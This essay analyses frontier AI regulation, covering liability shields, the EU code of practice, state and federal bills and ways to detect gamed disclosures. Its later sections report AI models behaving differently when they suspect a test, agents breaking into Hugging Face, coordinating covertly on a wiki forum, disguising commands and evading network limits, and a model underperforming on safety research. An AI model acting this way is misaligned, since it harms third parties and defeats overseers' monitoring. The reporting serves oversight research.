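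The quality of the warnings has varied. Nelson and Pritchard (2016), in *Carrot or Stick?*, compared companies' descriptions of their risks before and after the SEC began requiring them in annual reports in late 2005. While the descriptions were voluntary, companies at high risk of lawsuits listed more risks, revised the wording more from year to year and wrote more readably than companies at low risk. After the mandate, the low-risk companies improved and the gap narrowed. Investors had also learned significantly more about a company's riskiness from the high-risk companies' voluntary descriptions, but that advantage disappeared under the mandate.

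So the offer of protection produced better warnings, but mainly from companies that expected lawsuits. The same may well be true of AI developers. A developer that thinks nobody could sue it successfully has little reason to write a careful warning in return for a shield. A mandate would apply to that developer too, though the result might be a longer document that is no more informative.

Courts also have to be willing to reject poor warnings. In May 2001 American Express told investors that it expected much smaller losses on its high-risk bonds for the rest of the year, and in July it announced a further $826 million charge. In *Slayton v. American Express* (2010), a federal appeals court found the company's warning too vague to earn protection. The company won anyway, because the shareholders had not adequately alleged that it knew the forecast was false. *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk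 Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (Cazier, McMullin and Treu, 2021) found that judges and SEC staff were, if anything, less likely to criticize long, generic risk disclosures than short, specific ones.

Suppose, for example, that lawsuits over the dosing model would cost its developer $10 million without immunity, and that a precise warning about kidney patients would guarantee immunity but cost $3 million in lost sales. The developer would gain by writing the precise warning instead of a vague one only if the chance of a court rejecting the vague one were above 30%.

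The comparison with securities law is also weaker because the RISE Act would remove a different kind of risk. A company risks a lawsuit over a forecast only if it makes one, so the 1995 law removes a risk that the company creates by speaking. A patient's claim over a wrong dose exists whether or not the developer publishes a model card, and the RISE Act would cancel that claim as a reward for publishing. The increase in forecasts after 1995 is therefore weak evidence of how developers would respond to the RISE Act. The evidence on warnings is more relevant, because under both schemes a company writes a warning to earn protection.

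### The dispute over immunity

Supporters of a shield argue that fear of lawsuits makes developers less candid about known failures. Lummis also argues that developers face legal risk even when trained professionals use their products responsibly, and that different rules in each state discourage investment.

Critics answer that the documents cost developers little compared with what immunity is worth. If a model card costs $200,000 to prepare and the immunity saves $5 million in lawsuits, the public has given up far more than the company spent. Large developers also publish some of this information already, partly because California requires it, and the public gains nothing new by rewarding them for it. The RISE Act would disclose more than SB 3444, because it would also make public system prompts and the instructions given to raters.

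Lawsuits can themselves force disclosure. In discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over relevant evidence, plaintiffs can obtain documents that a company would not otherwise publish. Minnesota's lawsuit against tobacco companies in the 1990s uncovered millions of pages of internal records, including evidence of what the companies had known about addiction. But lawsuits are slow, usually begin only after someone is harmed, and often end in confidential settlements. They would be a poor way to learn about a dangerous model in time to prevent an accident.

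A liability shield cannot work well unless plaintiffs can get the developer's relevant internal files. Under the RISE Act, a patient can defeat the immunity by showing that the developer was reckless or left a known failure out of its published documents. The evidence is in the developer's files, and the patient never sees them if a judge dismisses the case because the published documents look complete. Congress could avoid this by letting plaintiffs obtain test results and internal reports about the particular failure before a judge rules on immunity.

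The Trump administration opposes immunity. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee on September 15, 2026 that the government should not give AI companies a liability exemption, according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (2026). He said safety was best served if developers were "liable for what they build and generate". He repeated the position on CNBC the following week, saying that the administration would not relieve the companies of liability, as Pringle (2026) reported in *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*.

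Bessent was responding to calls for a slowdown in AI development, including an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. FedScoop describes Amodei's request as a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations while companies work toward voluntary standards. That sounds more like permission for competitors to talk to each other than immunity from injured people's claims. OpenAI's support for SB 3444 is a better example of what Bessent opposes.

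Relying on lawsuits also has a weakness, because even without immunity, nobody knows how much liability developers face. Eastland (2026) explains in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that there are few precedents on who pays when an AI agent causes harm or how careful its developer has to be. Both the company that built the model and the user who instructed it shape what it does, so each can blame the other.

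A House Democrat's draft bill would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The bill could work together with a liability shield, though supporters of the two ideas would probably see each other as opponents. Clearer liability would give developers a reason to earn a legal defense, and legislators could then require them to fix known faults and allow testing by outsiders, as well as disclose documents.

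A narrower protection would address the fear of candor more directly. US courts generally do not let a plaintiff use a repair made after an accident to prove negligence, because doing so would discourage repairs. A legislature could treat prompt public warnings the same way. The developer in the dosing example could then publish the kidney problem without giving the patient an admission to use in court, but the patient could still sue and prove fault with other evidence. Guerrero and Innes's findings on environmental audits give this approach some support, since they favored keeping audit reports out of court over sweeping immunity.

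## Easing supervision of frontier developers that open up

Supervision starts before any accident, when officials ask how a developer tests its models, demand documents or delay a release, while a shield from lawsuits matters only afterwards. The EU offers simpler supervision to developers that sign a code of practice. In the United States, the most valuable relief on offer is exemption from state law, which several proposals for Congress would grant.

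### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that these duties generally apply above 10^25 training operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Act gives little detail on how to meet these duties. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, supplies the detail.

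A signatory submits its safety framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. It reports serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, and sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the problem. It also lets independent evaluators test each new model, unless the model is about as safe as an earlier one, or safer. The code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days.

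In return, a signatory can cite the code as evidence that it complies with the Act. A company that refuses to sign has the same legal duties but must prove compliance in some other way. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that non-signatories compare their own measures with the code's and explain the gaps. It also warns that they may face more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply. This is a sensible basis for relief, because officials who already have the documents have less to ask for, whether or not signatories are more careful.

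Signing may also reduce a fine. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and requires the Commission to take commitments under the code into account, but it doesn't specify how much weight they carry. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million. If it puts the chance of such a fine at 5% and expects signing to reduce the fine by a fifth, signing would save it €3 million on average. Following the code could easily cost more than that, so simpler proof of compliance is probably the stronger reason to sign.

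OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must prove in another way that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

The AI Office does not screen companies before they sign the code. Even EPA's Performance Track, which relied on paperwork, checked applicants' enforcement records first. A signatory gets the benefit by promising to follow the code, and the AI Office has to find out later whether it does. A company that stops following the code can no longer cite it as proof of compliance. The code also loses its role as proof once the EU publishes a formal technical standard for the same duties.

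The Commission promised that for the first year it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. That benefit ended in August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. Only four months have passed since then, a short time for an investigation of this kind, so it is too early to tell whether signatories receive fewer requests or pay smaller fines. The number of requests would be easy to compare if the Commission published how many it sends to each company.

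### State duties in California, New York and Illinois

The three US state laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, impose duties on developers without offering lighter treatment in return for compliance. All three require large developers to publish a safety framework. The California law inspired the other two, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*.

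New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires more detailed frameworks than California's SB 53 does, and developers must report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. The Illinois law is the only one of the three to require outside audits. Large developers will need one every year from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. California and New York legislators considered a similar requirement but dropped it, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research organization. The final laws in those two states only require developers to disclose whether they used outside assessors.

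In California, employees may therefore have to do much of the checking. SB 53 protects staff who report that their company has broken the law or created a specific and substantial danger, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel for such reports. Like the two inspectors in the Southwest Airlines case, these employees can reveal what the company left out.

The one small bargain is a clause in SB 53 that lets a developer meet an equivalent federal standard for incident reports instead of the state's. This removes duplicated work without lowering the standard.

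The state laws also change what Congress can offer developers. Now that developers have duties under state law, a federal law that removed those duties would have some value to them.

### Early access for the US government

In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the US government access to their strongest models up to 30 days before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, also has agreements to test unreleased models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CSIS.

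Here the developer gives government staff access to test the model itself, which produces much better evidence than a company's summary of its own tests. But the order does not guarantee any particular relief in return. It disclaims any licensing requirement, so a company that refuses access should in principle be free to release its model anyway.

Events that month made this look doubtful. On June 12 the government issued an export control directive that barred non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Anthropic had to withdraw both until July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). OpenAI later limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis concludes that this amounts to a licensing system in practice. *Responsible Innovation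 at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, goes further and describes the administration as "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria".

The government had a serious reason to be cautious. CSIS notes that Mythos had reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems, and an attacker could have used that ability too. Officials who learn of such a danger a week before release have little time to wait for Congress to act.

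Still, the licensing argument is a persuasive account of companies' incentives. A developer that has watched a rival lose its two best models for 19 days will probably ask officials before releasing its next one, whatever assurances the order contains. The two cases are weaker evidence of how often officials intervene. A formal license would also give developers things they now lack, such as published criteria and a right of appeal.

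### The September accord and its deadlines

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

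The companies must hire their auditors a month before the standards are due, so an auditor who starts work in December will have to wait for the standards or use the company's own rules. Companies could also use that month to settle on controls that suit them, and then argue that the national minimum should match what they already do.

The White House has not stated a reward for joining the accord, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has ruled out an exemption from liability. Companies may hope to avoid something worse, such as a stricter law or another sudden directive. Meta's participation fits this explanation, since the company refused to sign the EU's code. However, if the accord persuades Congress that a law is unnecessary, every developer benefits, including one that signs and then does very little.

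### What a developer gains when the terms are secret

In early November 2026, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework for early access (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). This secrecy makes it hard for a developer to judge whether cooperating is worthwhile.

Suppose government testing delays a launch by 30 days and costs the developer $100 million, while a forced withdrawal after release would cost it $500 million. Early access then pays for itself only if it lowers the chance of a forced withdrawal by at least 20 percentage points. Published terms would let the developer estimate that reduction. Without them, early access might even raise the chance, because testers could discover a dangerous ability that officials would otherwise have missed. The Coors Brewing Company faced a similar problem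 when it reported emissions that Colorado would never have found. Anthropic's existing testing agreement did not prevent the June directive.

A developer can still gain from cooperating. Government testers may know things about weapons or foreign hackers that company staff don't, and an early warning gives the company time to fix a problem before launch. Cooperating may also earn goodwill, but that depends on who is in office, and a company that loses it cannot ask a court to restore it.

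Officials have good reasons to keep their test questions secret. If they published them, developers could train models to pass, and questions about biological weapons might help an attacker. But the government could publish the terms of the exchange, including who decides, how long a decision may take, what kinds of ability can delay a release and how a company can object, without making any test easier to cheat on. Outsiders could then also check whether two companies with similar results receive similar treatment, which would matter especially to a developer that has quarreled with the administration.

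### The FRONTIER Act

Congress can override state laws, a power known as preemption. This relieves developers of duties that state officials would otherwise enforce. The main proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan U.S. House bill that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in July. Its federal duties would increase with a developer's size, measured over the previous three years.

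| Developer | Who qualifies | Main federal duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model, and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish a safety framework and follow it, pay for a yearly audit of whether it did, and send confidential summaries of the risks from internal use |
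| Very large | Has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion | Have a licensed private verifier judge, at least every six months, whether its precautions are adequate |

These duties are stronger than California's in some important ways. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so a developer could not satisfy the law by promising very little. The licensed verifier would judge whether the precautions are good enough, as well as whether the company followed its own rules. A developer could be fined up to $1 million for each day a violation continues. States would keep a role, since their attorneys general could request the reports and sue to enforce the federal duties.

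In exchange, states could no longer impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports. They could still regulate how people and businesses use AI, protect children and apply general laws. The bill doesn't define "new", so a state might argue that a duty already in force is not new. But in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) expects the bill to preempt SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

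Any company that builds or owns an AI model would receive this relief, whatever its size. Part of this breadth may have little effect, because the bill defines catastrophic risk in terms of frontier models. But its clause on incident reports covers safety and security incidents involving any AI model. Suppose thieves steal a biology model that a company trained with half the threshold amount of computing. The bill would not require the company to report the theft, and a state could not pass a law aimed at AI developers that required it to.

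A laboratory that spends billions of dollars on research but sells nothing would also not need a safety framework or an audit. Even if it had trained a frontier model, it would not count as "large" without revenue. States could not add those requirements, and the Commerce Department could not extend them to the laboratory, because the bill lets it raise the thresholds but not lower them. That restriction will matter more as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing.

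The relief also doesn't depend on compliance. A developer that hid an incident could face federal fines but would remain free of the state duties. In this respect the bill is a bargain between Congress and the whole industry, and only the fines and the verifiers give an individual company a reason to be frank.

The bill also does not delay preemption, so states would lose their powers on enactment. Large developers would not have to publish a federal framework for at least a year after that, and licensing the first verifiers would take longer. In the meantime, a developer could have fewer duties than it has today. Congress could fix this by delaying preemption of each state duty until the corresponding federal duty begins.

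The discussion draft that preceded the bill limited preemption to three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), but the version introduced in July has no time limit. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills had cleared committee by September 17 but none had reached the House floor. Like the RISE Act, the FRONTIER Act will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

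### Relief only for equivalent duties

ARI proposes a much narrower form of preemption. Complying with a federal duty would satisfy a state duty only if the federal one covers the same conduct and is at least as protective. Other state laws would stay in force, and states could demand more than the federal minimum.

Suppose federal law required developers to report stolen models within 72 hours. A developer that did so would also satisfy a state rule with a 15-day deadline. If a state set a 24-hour deadline, the developer would have to meet that too, because the federal rule would be less protective. A developer that missed the federal deadline could not rely on federal compliance to satisfy the state rule. This arrangement extends the principle behind SB 53's clause on incident reports, and it makes the relief depend on what each company does.

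ARI's blueprint would require more openness than the FRONTIER Act in some areas. Government examiners would test models and inspect safety practices from the start, because no healthy market of private verifiers exists yet, and private verifiers could join them later. Developers would report quarterly on how far AI has taken over their own research, and would report any major change within four business days. The blueprint would protect a company that corrects its own filing errors in good faith, and a truthful disclosure alone would never lead to a penalty. The whole law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

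The main objection is that developers would still have to keep track of 50 state legislatures. They would also need to know whether each federal duty is at least as protective as its state counterpart, which is easy to judge for a deadline but hard for the quality of a safety test. A court might take years to decide. An agency could reduce the uncertainty by publishing a list of state duties it considers equivalent.

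### Anthropic's leaked draft

In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. The draft would require outside evaluators to assess developers' models and practices. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the bill would preempt some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not child-safety or civil-rights laws.

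Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a license, and they could certify their own qualifications. Critics expect them to compete by offering developers the least demanding checks. Hashim adds that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. With state laws preempted, only Congress could strengthen the rules. Hashim also says the draft's provisions on company security, models escaping their developers' control, and the automation of AI research improve on the FRONTIER Act.

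The draft seemed to conflict with Anthropic's earlier position. Sunil (2026), in *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*, reports that in June the company urged Congress not to block state rules without a rigorous federal law on catastrophic risks. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, replied that this was still its view, in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino argued that preemption should be narrow and in exchange for a national policy that is generally stronger than the state laws it replaces. The draft would preserve state liability and whistleblower laws, and Anthropic would revise it to keep a role for states in setting standards for evaluators. Cimino also pointed out that some members of Congress won't support a law that doesn't limit regulation somewhere.

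That last argument is realistic, and any bill that passes may well include some preemption. But the draft secured little in exchange for preemption. Illinois requires independent audits, which the draft would replace with evaluators who vouch for themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on December 7 that congressional offices had asked for the text, that the team had gone beyond its task and that he had not read the document, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*.

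### Limits on the power to stop a model

All three proposals would also reduce the uncertainty developers have faced since the June directive by setting rules for when the government can block a model. For example, officials might learn that a released model could help attackers shut down hospitals across the country.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could issue a provisional order that day, lasting up to 45 days, and the developer could request a hearing before the department. A final order could follow for 90 days at a time. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through this process. This would protect developers from improvised directives, though the government might still cite a different danger, such as espionage. Until a provisional order became final, a developer could challenge it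 in court only on constitutional grounds, so an order that lapsed after 45 days might never face ordinary review.

ARI would also let officials act on Monday, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. Anthropic's draft would require the Commerce Department to petition a federal court first, so the model would stay available until a judge acted. The judge would not defer to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

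Cimino compares the draft's procedure to the rules for urgent workplace and chemical hazards, and argues that courts should guard against abuse of such a large power. Mowshowitz replies that some AI accidents may be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to stop the model first and argue afterward. Mowshowitz's view is more convincing for a risk of this size, because a mistaken delay could kill many people, while a developer wrongly ordered to stop would lose a few days' sales if a judge could review the order quickly. ARI's 72-hour limit comes closest to letting officials act quickly while giving the developer an early hearing in court.

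### How much preemption is worth

Supporters of preemption want to spare developers rules that differ from state to state. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Obernolte as promising developers "clear rules of the road". National rules would also protect people in states that have no frontier AI law.

But the present patchwork of state laws is fairly mild. CSIS finds that the laws share the same core duties, and that the most demanding proposals have gained little support. A developer can meet both the New York and California deadlines by reporting every incident within 72 hours, and sooner when lives are in immediate danger. It can also write one framework detailed enough for every state. Replacing these laws would save some paperwork, but Hashim expects stronger state laws soon, and a large developer would probably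 value protection from future laws much more.

If the relief mainly blocks future laws, Congress should ask developers for more than today's state duties, because a federal law that only matches those duties gives the public very little in return. LawAI, a legal research group, called the June draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework, but argued that it should not pass without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. A time limit on the relief would also help, because developers would need Congress to renew it and so would have a reason to keep supporting a good federal system.

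The table compares the arrangements. The accord and the early-access framework have blanks where the government has not stated terms.

| Arrangement | What the developer discloses | Relief | Who verifies | What ends the relief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Safety framework, model reports and serious incidents | Simpler proof of compliance, probably fewer requests, and some weight in setting fines | The AI Office and independent evaluators | Failure to follow the code, or a formal EU standard that replaces it |
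| California, New York and Illinois laws | Safety framework and incidents | None, except that California may accept a federal incident report instead of its own | State officials, and outside auditors in Illinois from 2028 | For California's exception, falling short of the federal standard |
| Early access under the June order | The unreleased model | Not stated | Government testers | Not stated |
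| September accord | Internal controls, to an outside auditor | Not stated | Auditors that the companies hire | Not stated |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Model reports and incidents, plus a safety framework from large developers | Freedom from state rules on the same subjects, and a single federal process for emergency orders | Outside auditors, licensed verifiers for the largest developers, and the Commerce Department | Only a new act of Congress |
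| ARI's blueprint | Safety framework, access for examiners, and quarterly reports on automated research | A federal duty also satisfies an equivalent or weaker state duty | Government examiners, perhaps with private verifiers later | Failure to meet the federal duty, or expiry after nine years |
| Anthropic's draft | Models and practices, to outside evaluators | Freedom from some state rules, and a court decision before the government can block a model | Registered evaluators who certify themselves | Only a new act of Congress |

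## Checking whether an AI developer's disclosures are gamed

Most arrangements now offered to frontier developers rely heavily on test results and incident reports that the developers write themselves. Outsiders can rarely repeat the tests, but gaming often leaves signs that a regulator can look for. The table lists four patterns.

| Pattern | Sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting the best of many tries | The score drops on a fresh test | Ask how many tries there were, and retest the released model |
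| Testing only where results will be good | Safety tests cover different uses from the ones customers pay for | Fix the list of tests before anyone knows the results |
| Vague or late statements | Percentages without counts, or incidents that outsiders announce first | Ask for counts and dates |
| Models that behave differently when tested | The model's reasoning mentions tests, or incidents in real use follow clean test results | Compare behavior in tests with behavior in real use |

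### The best of many tries

Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by showing people two anonymous answers to the same question and asking which they prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta privately tested 27 variants there before releasing Llama 4 in 2025. *Fixed or just hidden* (Hochberg, 2026) cites this as an example of selection among models.

A company that tests many variants and publishes the best score will usually look better than it is, even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose scores vary only by luck and follow a normal distribution. A single try has a 93.3% chance of landing below a point 1.5 standard deviations above the average. The chance that ten tries all land below that point is 0.933^10, or about 50%. The best of ten tries is therefore above that point half the time, and its mean is also about 1.5 standard deviations above the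 average. If the average score is 70 and the standard deviation is 4 points, a company that publishes the best of ten tries will report about 76. With 27 tries, it will report about 78.

Meta's variants were different models, so some were probably better than others, and choosing the best is a sensible way to develop a product. The published score is still too high, because choosing the top score also selects for luck. Suppose real differences and luck each have a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest-scoring of 27 variants would score about 8.5 points above average, but roughly half of that would be luck, so the same model would score about 4 points lower on a fresh test. An auditor can therefore estimate how much of a score was luck by retesting the released model with new questions.

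Safety tests need a further check because attackers also get many tries. If a safeguard fails 1% of the time, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. A developer that reports only the 1% figure is accurately describing a single attempt, but a regulator needs to know how often persistent attackers succeed.

### Tests chosen for their results

A developer can also mislead while publishing every test result, if it ran only easy tests. In one experiment that Hochberg describes, Anthropic researchers gave standard safety training to models that had learned to cheat in real coding environments. The models then behaved well in tests that resembled a chat, but remained misaligned when they worked as agents, carrying out tasks over many steps. A system card that reported only the chat tests would have been accurate but falsely reassuring.

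Suppose customers use a model for agent work 80% of the time and for chat the rest, and it does something harmful in 2% of agent tasks and 0.1% of chats. Its overall rate is about 1.6%, sixteen times what the developer would report if it tested only chat. An auditor can look for this omission by comparing the safety tests in a system card with the tests the developer uses to advertise the model. If the advertising features long coding tasks and the safety tests are short conversations, the developer has probably left out the riskier use. An auditor should also ask about any test that appears in one system card but not the next.

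As with other disclosures, the regulator can prevent such gaps by fixing the list of tests in advance. For AI models, the list should also name the uses the tests must cover. The developer should still be free to add tests, because it often knows about risks the regulator hasn't thought of.

### Vague and late statements

Precise figures give readers grounds to dispute a developer's interpretation. OpenAI described the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face as the product of "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", including tasks that seemed impossible to its agents. But it also reported that 198 of the 898 tasks in the test had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on a shared message board. Hochberg uses those figures to argue that nothing in the combination was unusual, since tests often contain flawed or impossible tasks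 and developers build agents to persist.

Outside reviews can be vague too, and a good one states its own limits. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written by three METR staff members, discloses that the review was fairly light and relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. It adds that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing. Knowing this, readers can give the review some weight without mistaking it for an inspection of the company's records.

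A developer may report an incident late because it chose to say nothing or because it did not know, and a regulator should treat the two cases differently. Anthropic's first count of its models' intrusions was incomplete because the company did not know about one of them. Its July search found three intrusions but missed a set of records, which the company found in August while gathering material for METR. Those records contained a fourth intrusion, from January, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

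To distinguish slow detection from slow reporting, a regulator needs at least three dates: when the incident happened, when anyone at the company first suspected it, and when the company reported it. Anthropic's fourth intrusion took about seven months to find and perhaps one to publish. Better monitoring can address slow detection, but slow reporting calls for a deadline or a penalty. The dates should come from internal messages and logs as well as the company's summary.

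### Models that behave differently when tested

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests AI models before developers release them. In 96% of runs in one such test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to Ifeng's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

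Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested. It weakens what an auditor can infer from good behavior, because the model may behave well only when it suspects a test. Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a model would do serious harm in real use. If a harmful model would fail the test 90% of the time, a clean result lowers that estimate to about 2%. If a harmful model usually recognizes the test and fails only 10% of the time, a clean result lowers it only to about 18%.

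More runs of the same test don't help much. At AISI's rate, the model would consider that it might be in a test in 480 of 500 runs. If it behaved well in all 500, the auditor could be fairly confident that it misbehaves less than 0.6% of the time when it considers that possibility. For when it doesn't, the other 20 runs would rule out only misbehavior rates above about 14%. The model may have suspected a test even in some of those 20, since a model can recognize a test without writing it down.

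Even a candid developer can publish every run, describe its methods fully and believe its own conclusion, yet still reveal little about how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect it is being tested. Penalties for false statements and rewards for openness cannot fix this, because the developer has hidden nothing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, the evaluation company Apollo Research saw so much evaluation awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it expected to learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

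The 96% figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaved differently because it suspected a test, since a model may consider the possibility, dismiss it and carry on. Anthropic has a narrower measure, which uses tools that read a model's internal activity. These tools linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the post that reports the 43% figure, objects that the company barely estimates how much, or in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behavior. An auditor needs that estimate most, because frequent suspicion does no harm if the model is just as careful when it suspects nothing.

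A model's suspicion that it is being tested would matter less if it were just as common in ordinary use, since the model would then be cautious there too. Developers can check how often the model mentions tests in customer conversations that their privacy rules let them examine. They can also make some tests more realistic and see whether the model behaves worse when it is less suspicious.

Bad behavior in a test is informative even if the model thinks the test is simulated. In July 2026 an older model, Claude Mythos 5, took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs of an AISI cybersecurity test, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated. But in later experiments, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that its reasons for believing this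 were invalid, and that it frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Their paper, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, advises evaluators to treat bad behavior under that belief as important evidence of a failure.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. The improvement could come from better training or from models noticing that they are being tested. A regulator deciding whether to reduce oversight should not credit better training until someone has ruled out that the models noticed the test.

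### What developers have disclosed, and what prompted them

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is the third edition of a project that scores AI companies on what they disclose about how they build their models and how people use them. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though part of the fall may reflect new questions and newly added companies. The index mainly rewards disclosure itself, so a company could score well by publishing poor results, or badly while running a careful safety program in private.

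Almost all the disclosures the index counted were voluntary. The first edition, in 2023, used information that was already public. For the second, the index team asked companies to submit reports, and the 14 that did disclosed some information they had not published before. A public ranking can evidently get companies to disclose more without an offer of lighter oversight, though it may work less well on those that don't mind a low rank.

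Leading AI companies also made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in 2023. Wang and three colleagues later scored 16 of the companies on what they had disclosed about keeping those commitments, and Hochberg reports that the average company earned about half of the possible points. The public therefore could not confirm about half of what the companies had promised, and no independent body existed to enforce the promises. A company with a low score may still have kept its promises, because the researchers could count only public evidence.

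Individual incidents are better evidence of candor, because someone can compare what a company knew with what it said. For each incident, it helps to ask whether the company disclosed the information voluntarily, because the law required it, or because someone else had exposed the problem.

| Disclosure | What prompted it | What the company added |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents take over a German wiki forum | Exposure by the press | Confirmation, and a statement that it was working on a framework for more disclosure |
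| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face's announcement of the break-in | A technical report and cooperation with outside investigators |
| Anthropic's fourth intrusion | Preparation of records for METR | A report and a much wider search |
| An OpenAI agent gets around network restrictions, September 2026 | Apparently OpenAI's own decision | A report five days later |
| GPT-6 Astra does worse work on safety research | Apparently OpenAI's own decision | Test results and an account of its monitors' failure |

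It is not clear that a legal duty prompted any of these disclosures. The wiki incident is the most damaging for OpenAI. Its agents had used the forum as a message board, and the company's leaders had reportedly known for weeks before the press revealed it in September. Outsiders cannot tell how many other incidents have stayed private.

OpenAI's disclosure of the July break-in was only partly voluntary. The company recognized the intruders as its own agents only after Hugging Face had announced the attack, so it could hardly have volunteered the news earlier. But it then disclosed far more than the announcement had forced it to, publishing a technical report and working with METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, on an independent investigation. The investigators found that some 1,200 agents had coordinated through the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.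 Agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts examined. OpenAI reported that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs its own monitors use.

OpenAI then paused training and postponed its largest planned training run, at a cost it called significant. This is also evidence of how seriously it took the problem, because a pause costs money and is therefore harder to fake than a description of an incident as grave or minor.

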